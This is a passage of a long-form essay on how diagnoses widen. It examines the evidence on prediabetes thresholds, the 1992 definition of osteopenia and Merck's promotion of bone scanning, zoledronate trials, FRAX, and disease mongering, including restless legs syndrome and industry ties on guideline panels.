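The lifestyle programme might still help them. Losing weight and exercising lower blood sugar in most people, and HbA1c at the start of the trial strongly predicted who later developed diabetes. But even if the relative effect is the same, the absolute effect is smaller. The people whom the association's criteria added in Rotterdam had about a 7% chance of developing diabetes over ten years. If an intensive programme cut that by 58%, about 26 people would have to follow it for ten years to prevent one case.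 With the trial's long-run reduction of 24%, the number rises to about 60. The comparison with the trial's figure of 7 is rough, since the two studies may not have diagnosed diabetes in the same way. These figures count diagnoses prevented, not complications such as heart attacks or amputations.

### Progression and return to normal

A common estimate is that 5 to 10% of people with prediabetes develop diabetes each year, and *Evidence‐based ranking of diabetes prevention in prediabetes*, a 2026 review of 378 trials, repeats it. If that rate held steady, 40 to 65% would have diabetes after ten years, whereas the Rotterdam figure was 14%. Both figures can be right for the groups they describe, because "prediabetes" covers very different levels of risk.

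Davidson and Kahn collected studies that followed people in the lower and upper parts of the prediabetes range separately. People with a fasting glucose of 110 to 125 mg/dL were on average 4.6 times as likely to develop diabetes as those between 100 and 109. In the Framingham Offspring Study, 20% of men in the upper part of the range developed diabetes within four years, compared with 4.5% in the lower part. For HbA1c, people in the upper part of the range had 3.7 times the risk of those in the lower part.

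Marx cites a 2018 Cochrane Library review of studies, which found that 17 to 59% of people with prediabetes returned to normal, depending on the study. Some of them changed their habits, but many probably just had a second test. Blood sugar fluctuates and laboratories are imprecise, so a person whose true level is near the threshold can test above it one month and below it the next. According to Marx, someone with an HbA1c of 6.2%, in the middle of the association's range, could test as normal or diabetic from this variation alone. A high rate of return is therefore better evidence that a single test classifies people unreliably than that they can cure prediabetes.

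More than half of Americans over 65 meet the criteria for prediabetes, but the label predicts diabetes poorly in old age. Mary Rooney of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues followed 3,421 adults with an average age of 76 for six and a half years. Those with prediabetes were more likely to return to normal blood sugar or die than to develop diabetes, whichever definition the researchers used.

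Marie McDonnell, who directs the diabetes programme at a Boston hospital, replies in Endocrine News that the greater danger is missing diabetes itself, which about a quarter of people over 65 have. Red cells change with age in ways that can make HbA1c read too high or too low, so she recommends a glucose tolerance test for older patients who seem to be at risk. This is a good reason to test them, but it doesn't show that patients without diabetes benefit from learning that they have prediabetes.

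### Early warning or needless alarm

Yudkin and Montori object to the diagnosis partly because it burdens patients in much the same ways that Woolf and Rothemich listed for diabetes. They estimate that fewer than half of those diagnosed will develop diabetes within ten years. Marx cites an ethnographic study of clinics in which patients with a pre-disease thought of themselves as ill, and most doctors felt that marginal results called for immediate action.

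Montori's other objection would hold even if the tests were perfect. He compares people at risk to fish whom doctors tell to swim against a current of poverty, isolation and poor food, while nobody does anything about the current. He and Yudkin want governments to change those conditions instead. But according to Marx, population-wide measures have shifted average body weight slightly without reducing diabetes.

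Defenders of the category point out that it finds people at higher risk. *Comparing different definitions of prediabetes with subsequent risk of diabetes* pooled data on 76,513 people and found that every current definition identified with reasonable accuracy those likely to be diagnosed with diabetes within five years. The thresholds that performed best were lower than those in use, which complicates critics' case for raising them. But the threshold that best predicts who will develop diabetes may not be the one at which treatment does more good than harm.

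Selvin would keep the diagnosis but tie it to risk, as cardiologists do with risk calculators. She suggests starting with people who have both a raised fasting glucose and a raised HbA1c. Sue Kirkman, a co-author of the association's classifications, agrees that a single category loses information, because people at the bottom of the range have hardly more risk than those with normal results. But she thinks the term is useful for telling patients that they need monitoring. Winter and Jialal (2026), in *Should Prediabetes Be Classified as a Treatable Disease?*, go much further and urge guideline panels to consider classifying prediabetes as a disease.

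The association usually defends the diagnosis by saying that it motivates people to change their habits. Robert Gabbay, then its chief scientific and medical officer, made this case while conceding that the risk in older adults "may be smaller than we thought". Lam answers that doctors shouldn't use scare tactics to motivate anyone. The evidence on screening gives Gabbay's argument little support. According to Marx, a review for the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that assesses screening, found no reduction in deaths after ten years and too little data on other health outcomes.

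A more practical argument for the label in the United States is that Medicare pays for a diabetes prevention course if the patient has a diagnosis of prediabetes. McDonnell notes that the exercise and diet would help an older person regardless of their effect on her blood sugar. As with support in English schools, Medicare could provide the course without the label.

### The association's 2026 standards

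The association's standards for 2026, published in December 2025, keep all three ranges but note that risk extends below the bottom of each range and rises disproportionately towards the top. They recommend testing everyone from the age of 35, and younger adults who are overweight and have another risk factor. They also recommend yearly tests and advice on lowering risk for anyone with prediabetes. The association reserves "aggressive interventions" for people at very high risk, such as those with an HbA1c above 6.0% or with impaired results on both the fasting and the tolerance test. In effect, the treatment advice prioritises the upper band, as Kahn wanted the definition to do, but the label still applies from 5.7%.

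Weight loss remains the main treatment, with a goal of 5 to 7% of body weight for people at high risk (Patient Care Online, 2025). Metformin is the second choice. The association's 2022 advice was that the drug slows progression but works less well than lifestyle programmes over time (*Prevention or Delay of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, 2022), and the 2025 standards still named it as the drug option. It has seemed most suitable for people who are obese or under 60. The 2026 revision added a narrower use, preventing high blood sugar in high-risk patients taking a type of cancer drug called a PI3Kα inhibitor (Guideline Central, 2025). The US Food and Drug Administration had not approved metformin for preventing diabetes when Endocrine News examined the question, so American doctors who prescribed it for prediabetes did so off-label.

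## A research category that became a diagnosis: osteopenia

Osteopenia, or low bone mass, is the pre-disease for osteoporosis. It covers T-scores between −1 and −2.5, and like prediabetes it causes no symptoms. By some counts, more than half of American women over 50 have it. The experts who defined it in 1992 say they did so for researchers' convenience, but within about ten years many doctors were prescribing drugs for it.

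### Comparing everyone with a 30-year-old

The standard bone scan, called dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry or DXA, sends X-rays of two energies through the hip and lower spine. Bone and soft tissue absorb them differently, so a computer can work out how much mineral the bone contains. It then converts the measurement into a T-score:

T-score = (measured density − young adult average) / young adult standard deviation

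If young women's bone density averages 1.00 gram per square centimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.12, a woman who measures 0.80 has a T-score of about −1.7. One standard deviation is 10 to 15% of bone density, according to the medical reference site GPnotebook. A T-score of −2.5 means bones about 32% less dense than those of an average 30-year-old, according to the 2005 Seattle Times investigation *Disease expands through marriage of marketing and machines*.

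A woman's bone density is compared with that of young women, whatever her age. If scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of young women score below −1 when their bones are at their strongest. If the average woman in an older group scores −1.5 and the spread stays the same, about 53% of the group have osteopenia and 16% have osteoporosis. Once the average reaches −2.5, only about 7% still have normal scores.

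Measurements of white women show the same pattern. The figures below come from *Assessment of Fracture Risk and its Application to Screening for Postmenopausal Osteoporosis*, Kanis's 1994 summary of WHO's work on the subject.

| Age | Osteoporosis at the hip | Osteoporosis at the hip, spine or forearm |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | 3.9% | 14.8% |
| 60–69 | 8.0% | 21.6% |
| 70–79 | 24.5% | 38.5% |
| 80 and over | 47.5% | 70.0% |
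| All women from 50 | 16.2% | 30.3% |

Scanning more parts of the body nearly doubles the number of women with the disease.

Doctors have good reason to compare women's bone density with that of young adults, because older women break more bones. In one American group of women, the yearly fracture rate rose from 8 per 1,000 at ages 50 to 54 to 31 per 1,000 at ages 80 to 84 (Reid and Bolland, 2026, *Management of postmenopausal osteoporosis*). If doctors compared each woman with others her own age, they would call the same share abnormal at 55 and at 85, and would miss this rise. But a T-score reflects only bone density. Age also raises fracture risk independently of density, so a score of −2 is much more worrying at 80 than at 50.

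### Four days in Rome

Until the early 1990s, doctors usually diagnosed osteoporosis after a bone had broken. Better scanners in the 1980s created a demand for a definition based on bone density, but several attempts to agree on one failed (Wylie 2010, *Setting a Standard for a “Silent” Disease*). A WHO study group chaired by John Kanis of the University of Sheffield agreed on a definition when it met in Rome from 22 to 25 June 1992.

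Anna Tosteson, a health policy researcher who attended the meeting, described it to the American broadcaster NPR (Spiegel 2009, *How A Bone Disease Grew To Fit The Prescription*). She said the experts argued for two or three days about where to draw the line on a graph of falling bone density. It was hot, and someone whose name she could not remember finally stood up and drew one.

Her account makes the threshold sound more casual than it was. According to *A brief history of FRAX* (Kanis, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), the group agreed on the principles and then asked Kanis and Joe Melton to check the line against records from the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. The Seattle Times reports that the records showed about 16% of postmenopausal women in Rochester would break a hip in their lifetime, and about 16% had a density of −2.5 or worse.

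However, two equal percentages may not refer to the same women. Kanis and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold of −2.5 identifies only about 30 to 50% of the women who will have a fracture, and that WHO's 1994 report said so. For this reason, the WHO study group did not recommend scanning the whole population.

The experts also needed a name for women just above the osteoporosis cutoff. "Osteopenia" was already in use with a different meaning. In *How many women have osteoporosis?* (1992), Melton and colleagues applied it to anyone whose bone density was more than 2 standard deviations below the young average, which included 45% of white women aged 50 and over. The Rome group started its osteopenia range at −1. Tosteson says that they chose the term more or less without deliberation, because public health researchers like clear categories, and that they never imagined people would treat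 osteopenia as a disease. Kanis told NPR the same.

Both were recalling events 17 years later, after the category had become controversial, but other evidence mostly supports them. Kanis's 1994 summary discusses at length whom to scan and treat, and does not mention the category. *Drugs for pre-osteoporosis* (Alonso-Coello, López García-Franco and colleagues, 2008) points out that the group called its cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary".

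One person at the meeting foresaw the problem. Leo Lutwak, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist who has since retired, told The Seattle Times that he had argued against creating a diagnosis of osteopenia because he feared doctors would use it to label patients as diseased and then treat them with new bone drugs.

Drug companies helped pay for the meeting. Kanis's summary thanks the Rorer Foundation, Sandoz Pharmaceuticals and SmithKline Beecham, which matches The Seattle Times' description of two large drug companies and a drug-company foundation. Merck, which later profited most, is not listed. The newspaper names WHO's partner as the International Osteoporosis Foundation, but the summary names the European Foundation for Osteoporosis and Bone Disease. The sponsors had an interest in a definition that allowed diagnosis before a fracture, but nobody has shown that they influenced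 where the cutoffs were set.

### From the hotel to the doctor's office

In September 1995 the FDA approved Merck's drug Fosamax (alendronate), which slows bone loss. Analysts had predicted sales of a billion dollars in the first year, but early sales were disappointing. Merck hired a consultant, Jeremy Allen, to find out why, and he concluded that too few women were having their bones measured. A scan cost $200 to $300, and Allen remembers only a couple of hundred testing centres in the country. The Seattle Times reported Merck's figure as 750 machines.

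Allen persuaded Merck to set up a nonprofit, the Bone Measurement Institute, in 1995. Six respected osteoporosis researchers sat on its board, but Allen was its only employee and his desk at Merck was its only office. He promoted small, cheap machines that measure bone in the wrist, heel or finger. Merck lent money to one manufacturer, financed others and bought one. By Allen's account, Merck bought it to show how low prices could go, and later let it close.

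Richard Mazess, who founded the scanner manufacturer Lunar, says that Merck threatened to support his competitors when he refused to cooperate. Mazess had his own sales to protect, but independent specialists shared his medical objection. Women lose bone at different rates in different parts of the skeleton, so a wrist scan is a poorer guide to the hip and spine than scanning them directly. Merck's lawyer, Paul Strain, answered that the measurements are clearly correlated. He confirmed the broad outline of Allen's story and described the campaign as a normal part of bringing an effective drug to patients.

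In 1997 Congress passed the Bone Mass Measurement Act, which required Medicare to pay for bone scans. The Seattle Times reports that Merck's lobbyists helped persuade Congress. Spiegel adds that several other groups lobbied for the law, some with Merck's money, and that Allen had left the institute before most of this work. The law mainly helped people over 65, because Medicare covers few younger people, but it encouraged private insurers to cover the scans too.

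By Merck's count, the number of bone density scanners in the United States rose from 750 in 1995 to between 8,000 and 10,000 in 1999. Medicare claims for scans rose from 77,000 in 1994 to more than 1.5 million a year by 1999. Some of this growth would probably have happened without Merck, since scanners were improving and doctors finally had an effective drug to prescribe.

Steven Cummings, an osteoporosis researcher in San Francisco, thinks the printed report did the most to turn osteopenia into a condition that people felt they had to treat. Most of the bone-density machines printed a chart in green for normal, yellow for osteopenia and red for osteoporosis. Women worried when they saw the word, and doctors wanted to know what to do about it. In 1997 the FDA cleared a 5-milligram dose of Fosamax that, according to Cummings, Merck intended for women with osteopenia.

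Katie Benghauser, a former marathon runner in Virginia, received an osteopenia diagnosis and a prescription at about 54. Her bone density was only slightly below that of an average healthy 30-year-old. She told NPR that tripping on broken pavement never used to worry her, but now she was relieved each time that she hadn't broken a bone.

In July 1997 the FDA told Merck to stop calling menopause the most important cause of osteoporosis in its advertising, because this implied that all women develop the disease at menopause. The T-score remained in use, although experts at an FDA hearing in May 1999 discussed abandoning it because different machines could give the same woman very different scores. Lewis Sherwood, then director of the Bone Measurement Institute, conceded that the T-score was "not an ideal measurement" but argued that too many processes already depended on it.

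The study group defined osteopenia three years before Fosamax went on sale, without Merck's money. Merck made bone density measurement cheap and common, which did far more to spread the diagnosis than the Rome meeting could have done alone.

### Testing the drugs in women with osteopenia

Wider diagnosis would have mattered less if the drugs had clearly helped the women who received them. The evidence that they did came largely from four post-hoc analyses, which Alonso-Coello and colleagues re-examined in the BMJ in 2008. In a post-hoc analysis, researchers return to a finished trial and examine a group of participants they had not planned to study separately. Such analyses can suggest a benefit, but in small groups an apparent benefit can easily be due to chance.

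Alonso-Coello and colleagues concluded that proponents had overstated the benefits of treating osteopenia and underplayed the harms. They described women with osteopenia as at risk of being at risk, much as Lam and Lee later described prediabetes.

Because these women start with a low risk, a large relative reduction prevents few fractures. A healthy white woman of 50 with osteopenia has less than a 1% chance of breaking a hip in the next five years, according to The Seattle Times. If a drug halved that risk, doctors would have to treat more than 200 such women for five years to prevent one hip fracture. The actual benefit may be smaller. Susan Ott, a bone specialist at the University of Washington, said in 2009 that trials in women with osteopenia had found fewer spinal fractures but no difference in other fractures.

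The drug's side effects count on the other side of the break-even rule. Fosamax can irritate or ulcerate the oesophagus, and in rare cases part of the jawbone dies. Ott was also concerned about a few reports of thigh bones breaking spontaneously after years of treatment. At the time, nobody had studied, or planned to study, what happened to women who started the drug in their fifties and took it into old age.

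### Most fractures happen above the line

The best argument for paying attention to osteopenia is that women without osteoporosis have most of the fractures. According to Reid and Bolland, 80% of postmenopausal women with fractures don't meet the −2.5 definition of osteoporosis. *Zoledronate Reduces Vertebral Fracture Risk in Young Postmenopausal Women Without Osteoporosis* (Hannah, Alexander and Trump, 2026) gives a figure of about 70% for fragility fractures, which a minor fall can cause.

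Most fractures can occur in women without osteoporosis even though each of these women has a low risk. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 women have osteoporosis and each have a 20% chance of a fracture over ten years, while the other 840 each have an 8% chance. The women with osteoporosis would have 32 fractures and the others 67, or about two thirds of the total. A health service that treated only osteoporosis would therefore leave most fractures unprevented.

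Researchers at the University of Auckland tested whether women with osteopenia benefit from zoledronate, a drug from the same family as Fosamax. They used electoral rolls to recruit 2,000 such women aged 65 or over. *Decreased nonvertebral fracture incidence with zoledronate use for >3 years* describes the design, in which half of the women received four infusions of zoledronate, 18 months apart, and half received infusions of salt water. The researchers followed everyone for six years.

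In the main results, published in 2018, 190 women in the placebo group had had a fragility fracture, compared with 122 in the zoledronate group. This absolute reduction of 6.8 percentage points means that treating about 15 women for six years prevented one from having such a fracture. A later review, *Intravenous zoledronate for postmenopausal women with osteopenia and osteoporosis*, found high-certainty evidence that four doses reduce spinal and other fractures in women with osteopenia. It also found that they probably make little or no difference to hip fractures, which do the most damage.

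This was a trial of women with osteopenia from the start, unlike the analyses that Alonso-Coello and colleagues criticised. It resolves their objection for women over 65, but most of the women in Merck's advertisements were younger.

The same research group then studied women early in menopause. In *Fracture Prevention with Infrequent Zoledronate in Women 50 to 60 Years*, Bolland, Nisa and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,054 women to receive zoledronate at the start and again after five years, zoledronate only at the start, or only placebo. New Zealand's public research council paid for the trial, which ran from 2012 to 2023, and 95% of the women completed ten years.

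| Result after ten years | Two infusions | One infusion | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New spinal fracture on X-ray | 6.3% | 6.6% | 11.1% |
| Relative risk of a spinal fracture | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Relative risk of any fracture | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Treated to prevent one spinal fracture | 21 | 22 | |

The statistical evidence is stronger for two infusions (P = 0.04) than for one (P = 0.08). Harms were few. Eight treated women had uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye, and one had a milder inflammation on the eye's surface, together about 1.3% of those who received the drug. None had the jaw damage or unusual thigh fractures that had worried Ott.

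A weakness of the main outcome is that the researchers counted spinal fractures that showed on X-rays even if the women had not noticed them. A woman might reasonably care much less about such a fracture than about a broken wrist. The reduction in fractures of any kind makes this weakness less serious.

*Anti-fracture Efficacy of 5- or 10- Yearly Zoledronate in Women Aged 50-60y* found that zoledronate did not reduce spinal fractures in the first five years but more than halved them in the next five.

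The trial is weaker evidence for the osteopenia category than it seems. Women could enter with any T-score between 0 and −2.5, and the average was −0.4 at the spine and −0.5 at the hip. Many participants therefore had normal bone density under the Rome definition. The results suggest that women in their fifties can benefit from an infrequent infusion, but they do not show that women with T-scores below −1 benefit more than those above it.

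The trial was also run at a single centre, and about 85% of the women reported European ancestry. Molly Brett, a physician at the University of Colorado, did not expect it to change practice yet, because doctors do not usually scan women under 65 or treat those with normal bone density.

### From bone density to fracture risk

Kanis, who had chaired the Rome meeting, later led the effort to move treatment decisions away from the T-score. In 1997 Merck invited him and the Danish researcher Claus Christiansen to explain why Fosamax was selling poorly. By Kanis's account, they told the company that its strategy of treating everyone was untenable on medical, ethical and economic grounds. They offered to develop a way to identify the right patients for about $4 million, or three days of lost revenue. Merck declined. Eli Lilly gave the first grant instead, and Pfizer, Roche, Novartis and two scanner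 manufacturers later contributed, so drug companies also funded much of the alternative to the T-score.

The result was FRAX, a calculator that Kanis's team released in 2008. It estimates a person's ten-year chance of breaking a hip, and of breaking any of the hip, spine, upper arm or wrist. The inputs include age, sex, weight, height, smoking, heavy drinking, rheumatoid arthritis, long-term steroid use, a previous fracture and a parent's broken hip. Doctors can add hip bone density if they have it.

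The team chose ten years as a compromise between the chance of a hip fracture in a single year, which was often too small to mean much to patients, and lifetime risk, which hardly changes with age because older women have a higher risk each year but fewer years left. FRAX also allows for the chance that a person will die before having a fracture. Smoking, for example, weakens bones but barely raises the ten-year probability of a fracture, because it also kills people sooner.

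With FRAX, two women with the same T-score can get different advice. At a T-score of −2, a healthy 52-year-old has a low ten-year fracture risk and a 78-year-old who has already broken a wrist has a high one, although both would be yellow on the colour chart.

FRAX's developers have not published its algorithm, and they left out falls, which cause most fractures in older people, because the data were poor. Reid and Bolland think that the ten-year horizon hides the benefit that very old patients can get within three to five years, which may leave them undertreated. Doctors must still choose a risk threshold for treatment. Reid and Bolland suggest considering drugs at a ten-year risk of about 10 to 15%, depending on the drugs' cost and safety.

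In a Canadian study, FRAX predicted fractures about equally well with and without a bone density measurement. If that holds elsewhere, many women could get a reasonable estimate of their risk without a scan, even though a scan result still defines osteoporosis.

WHO is now reconsidering that definition. Reid and Bolland want doctors to diagnose osteoporosis in anyone whose calculated fracture risk is high enough to justify treatment. They think patients refuse drugs when a doctor tells them that they need treatment but don't have osteoporosis. But their proposal would make the diagnosis depend on local prescribing, so a cheaper drug could increase the number of people diagnosed. Doctors who follow the European blood pressure guideline already treat some people who don't have hypertension, which suggests that patients can accept a drug for risk alone.

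### A poor disease and a crude marker

Osteopenia was a poor disease category. It includes about one in seven young women at the peak of their bone strength, and the women in it have very different fracture risks. The label also frightened people whose chance of a serious fracture was small.

Low bone density is a useful risk marker. Each standard deviation of lost density multiplies fracture risk by 1.5 to 3.1, and Kanis notes that this gradient is somewhat steeper than the one linking cholesterol to heart disease. A 70-year-old woman with a T-score of −2 has a good reason to ask about zoledronate. The osteopenia label adds little, because a doctor who knows her T-score and age already knows more than the label conveys.

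The price and convenience of treatment matter more than where the osteopenia range begins. A dose of zoledronate costs between $40 and $500 in the United States, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' appraisal of the 2025 trial. A 56-year-old woman can weigh one infusion every five or ten years against her chance of a fracture in her sixties without anyone telling her she has a bone condition.

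## Disease mongering

Merck's campaign for cheap bone scanners is a standard example of what critics call disease mongering, which means widening the boundaries of illness to enlarge the market for treatment. Unlike medicalization, which can be a neutral term, disease mongering is an accusation, and people rarely apply it to their own work.

### Payer's list

The American health writer Lynn Payer popularised the term in her 1992 book *Disease-Mongers*. She meant attempts to persuade people who are essentially well that they are sick, or people who are slightly sick that they are very ill. Tiefer (2006), in *Female Sexual Dysfunction*, reprints the ten tactics that Payer identified, which amount to the following:

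1. Present a normal function as a fault that needs treatment.
2. Attribute suffering to people who may not feel any.
3. Define the disease so that it covers as many people as possible.
4. Describe the condition as a deficiency or a hormonal imbalance.
5. Recruit the right spin doctors.
6. Frame the issue in a particular way.
7. Choose statistics that exaggerate the benefits of treatment.
8. Measure the wrong outcome.
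9. Sell a technology as magic without risks.
10. Make a common symptom sound like a sign of serious disease.

Honest campaigners also frame issues and look for persuasive experts, so a good campaign for HIV testing would use a few of these tactics. The list is a useful description of how disease mongers work, but readers can't use it to tell them from honest campaigners.

In her subtitle, Payer blamed doctors and insurers as well as drug companies. Kirkus Reviews' *DISEASE-MONGERS* gives her example of a doctor who overstates a diagnosis so that the insurer will pay for the visit. That diagnosis may later stop the patient from getting insurance elsewhere. Payer wanted a national health insurance system that would not reward such diagnoses.

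### From the BMJ to a theme issue

Later writers concentrated on drug companies. *Selling sickness*, a BMJ article by a journalist, a family doctor and a pharmacologist (Moynihan, Heath and Henry, 2002), described informal alliances of company staff, doctors and consumer groups that presented conditions as widespread, serious and treatable. Moynihan and his colleagues accepted that everyone involved might have honourable motives. They gave five kinds of example.

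| Kind of case | Example | Drug on sale or in development |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process treated as a medical problem | Baldness | Finasteride |
| Mild symptoms treated as serious disease | Irritable bowel syndrome | Alosetron |
| Personal or social problem treated as a medical one | Social phobia | Moclobemide |
| Risk treated as a disease | Osteoporosis | Bisphosphonates such as Fosamax |
| Inflated estimate of how many people have a disease | Erectile dysfunction | Sildenafil (Viagra) |

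Moynihan (2012) recalls that a communications firm working for a drug company planned to make irritable bowel syndrome a "credible, common and concrete disease". The company withdrew alosetron, its drug for the syndrome, in 2000 after some patients developed dangerous bowel complications, and later brought it back under restrictions.

In April 2006 the journal PLoS Medicine published a theme issue on disease mongering, to coincide with the first international conference on the subject, in Newcastle, Australia. In *The Fight against Disease Mongering*, the guest editors, Moynihan and Henry (2006), admitted that the term still lacked an adequate working definition, and that their own beliefs, like those of people who defended awareness campaigns, rested "more on opinion than evidence".

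Tiefer, a psychologist who had organised a campaign against the diagnosis, wrote about female sexual dysfunction for the issue. In 1997 drug companies sponsored a conference on Cape Cod whose proceedings recorded widespread disagreement about how to define the condition. Pfizer then tested Viagra for "female sexual arousal disorder" and gave up in 2004, after trials in about 3,000 women were inconclusive. The next company to try, Procter & Gamble, tested a testosterone patch for a different diagnosis, "hypoactive sexual desire disorder", and advisers to the FDA voted unanimously against approving it.

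Tiefer infers that the companies were looking for any symptom a drug might treat. This is a reasonable reading of the change in diagnosis, and her evidence of sponsorship is strong, but she says less about how many women were harmed. Neither product was approved for women in the United States, though one researcher estimated that women received a fifth of prescriptions for men's testosterone products.

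### What the accusation requires

A charge of disease mongering makes four claims:

- Somebody has widened the boundary of an illness, or the public's idea of it.
- Some party gains from the wider boundary.
- That party promoted it.
- The people it newly takes in are worse off as a result.

Critics who accuse companies of disease mongering often leave out the claim that it causes harm. The definition in the BMJ article mentions wider boundaries and bigger markets, but not harm. By that definition, companies that paid to raise awareness of HIV would be disease mongers, although Moynihan and Henry call such work "surely" valuable. *Disease Mongering in Drug Promotion* (Mintzes, 2006) comes closer to including harm, because it considers only promotion that enlarges the pool of patients when treatment is unlikely to reduce illness. It also matters whether a company promoted the change, because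 a company can profit from a change it did nothing to bring about.

### Restless legs

People with restless legs syndrome feel an urge to move their legs because of an unpleasant sensation in them. The urge starts or worsens at rest, eases with movement and comes on mainly at night. A doctor should find all four features before making the diagnosis.

In 2003 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline began a campaign to raise awareness of restless legs syndrome. It issued press releases about early trials of ropinirole, a drug already approved for Parkinson's disease, and two months later publicised an unpublished survey it had funded. In 2005 ropinirole became the first drug the FDA approved for the syndrome. Woloshin and Schwartz (2006), in *Giving Legs to Restless Legs*, examined major newspapers' coverage from November 2003 to November 2005 and found 33 articles mainly about the syndrome.

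Almost two thirds of the newspaper articles on restless legs syndrome that Woloshin and Schwartz studied estimated how many people had it, often 1 in 10 adults, and none questioned the estimate. The 10% figure came from a study that asked people a single question, and so counted some who had leg cramps or nerve damage from diabetes. In a larger study, 7% of people reported all four diagnostic features, and 2.7% had moderately or severely distressing symptoms at least twice a week. The newspapers' figure would therefore include 100 of every 1,000 adults, of whom about 27 might need a drug. Woloshin and Schwartz think even 27 is too high, because people with leg trouble are more likely to agree to take part in a survey about it.

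The public estimate of how many people met the diagnostic criteria had grown, although the criteria themselves had not changed. The BMJ article had criticised the same thing in the case of erectile dysfunction. GlaxoSmithKline clearly stood to gain from the larger figure and promoted it. It also heavily subsidised the Restless Legs Foundation, to which a fifth of the articles referred their readers, and none of the journalists mentioned this funding.

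Harm is harder to establish. In a 12-week trial of ropinirole for restless legs syndrome, 73% of patients on the drug met the threshold for improvement, compared with 57% on placebo, but 40% felt nauseous, compared with 8% on placebo. For every 100 people treated, 16 more improved and 32 more felt sick than on placebo. Someone who hasn't slept properly for years might well accept that trade-off, but someone whose legs twitch once a month has little to gain from the drug.

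Of the 15 articles that named ropinirole, only one gave a figure for its benefit, only five mentioned any side effects, and a third used the language of miracles. Readers therefore got a lopsided picture. Woloshin and Schwartz did not measure how many people with mild symptoms went on to take the drug, so their study makes harm to these people likely but does not demonstrate it.

The evidence against ropinirole has since become stronger, and it also concerns patients with severe symptoms. Over months or years, drugs of this type can make restless legs worse, an effect called augmentation, and they can cause compulsive gambling or shopping. The longest trial available in 2006 had lasted 36 weeks. In its 2025 guideline, the American Academy of Sleep Medicine suggested that doctors not use ropinirole as a standard treatment. A company can therefore leave people worse off even when it promotes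 a real disease. This is a different problem from disease mongering, because the patients who stay on the drug longest are mostly those who are really ill.

### Who sits on the panels

Newspaper campaigns influence public opinion, but guideline panels decide who officially has a disease. Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) studied these panels systematically in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*. They drew up a list of common conditions from the costliest diseases and best-selling drugs in the United States, then looked for the latest publication since 2000 in which a panel had made decisions about each condition's definition.

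"Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry" (2013) examined 16 publications on 14 conditions. Ten proposed changes that would widen the definition, one would narrow it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. The panels widened definitions by creating "pre-disease" categories, lowering diagnostic thresholds, and proposing earlier or different diagnostic methods.

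| Way of widening | Examples |
|---|---|
| Creating a pre-disease | Prehypertension; "pre-dementia" and preclinical Alzheimer's disease |
| Lowering a threshold | High cholesterol (2002); ADHD, with a later age of onset; depression, without the bereavement exclusion; acid reflux, without a minimum severity |
| Diagnosing earlier or by a different method | Rheumatoid arthritis; multiple sclerosis, from a single scan; heart attack, from more sensitive tests; high cholesterol (2012), from an additional test |

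None of the 15 panels reported a rigorous assessment of the harms of its changes, though six briefly mentioned possible harms. The ADHD panel, for instance, named an increase in prevalence as the main potential drawback of raising the age of onset and suggested that the increase would be negligible.

Fourteen panels disclosed their members' ties to industry. On average, 75% of members had ties to drug or device companies, typically as consultants, paid speakers or recipients of research money. Members with ties were linked to a median of seven companies each, and they chaired 12 of the 14 panels. Almost all the companies with the most ties to a panel were selling or developing a drug for the condition the panel was defining.

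JNC 7, the panel that introduced the category of prehypertension in 2003, had 11 members, nine of whom had ties to industry. About half of those nine had links with 12 or more companies. Bristol-Myers Squibb, Merck and Novartis, which all sold drugs for high blood pressure, were each connected to eight of the 11 members. These companies could have gained from the new category, but the panel did not advise drugs for most people in it, and the study contains no evidence that the companies promoted it.

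### Do ties cause widening?

Moynihan and colleagues had no comparison group, so they say their data don't support the conclusion that panels widen definitions because companies pay their members. Only one of the 14 panels, the 2009 diabetes committee, reported no ties, and the effect of its changes was unclear.

Companies also hire the leading specialists in a disease, the same people whom professional societies put on panels. If three quarters of these specialists have financial ties to companies, a society that ignored these ties when choosing members would still end up with panels on which about three quarters of the members have them, whatever those panels decided.

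The study's figures show no obvious link between members' ties and widened definitions. Ten publications widened a definition, and in the eight with individual percentages available, an average of 72% of members had ties. The average was 70% in the five unclear cases. In the one panel that narrowed a definition, for anaemia in chronic kidney disease, the share was 88%. The panel did this even though 13 of its 17 members had ties to Amgen, which sold a drug for that anaemia. These averages don't show that ties affect definitions, but they cover too few panels to rule it out.

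Better comparisons exist for the related question of whether financial ties affect advice about drugs. In a 2020 systematic review in the BMJ, Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled four studies covering 86 guidelines. Guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device in question, but the confidence interval was 0.93 to 1.69, so chance could explain the difference. When the researchers added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews, the ratio was again 1.26 and the interval narrowed to 1.09–1.44. Ties probably have a modest effect on recommendations. It is harder to test whether they also affect disease definitions, because so few panels are free of them.

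A panel with many industry ties can still be right to widen a definition. About half the members of the panel that widened the definition of rheumatoid arthritis had such ties, but there is a good medical reason to diagnose the disease earlier, because it destroys joints and drugs work best before much damage has occurred. To judge the change, it is more useful to compare the joints saved with the side effects suffered by people whose symptoms would have gone away untreated than to count the panel members' sponsors.

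### The complaint that the term insults patients

The head of Britain's National Osteoporosis Society replied angrily to the 2002 article, calling it insulting to people with osteoporosis and saying it vastly understated the risk of disabling fractures. Another correspondent pointed out that far too many people who had already broken a bone in a fall were never considered for treatment. The same objection applies to restless legs syndrome. The radio host Rush Limbaugh had mocked the syndrome as a pseudo-illness, according to one of the newspaper articles that Woloshin and Schwartz studied.

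Moynihan answers that criticising how companies promote a condition does not imply that the condition doesn't exist. Woloshin and Schwartz also say that some people's symptoms are severe enough to be disabling. This is a fair defence of what they wrote, but "disease mongering" is a crude label, and a patient who hears it applied to her diagnosis might understandably think she is being called a dupe. Critics could avoid much of the offence by specifying who they think doesn't need treatment, such as people who have symptoms less than once a week.

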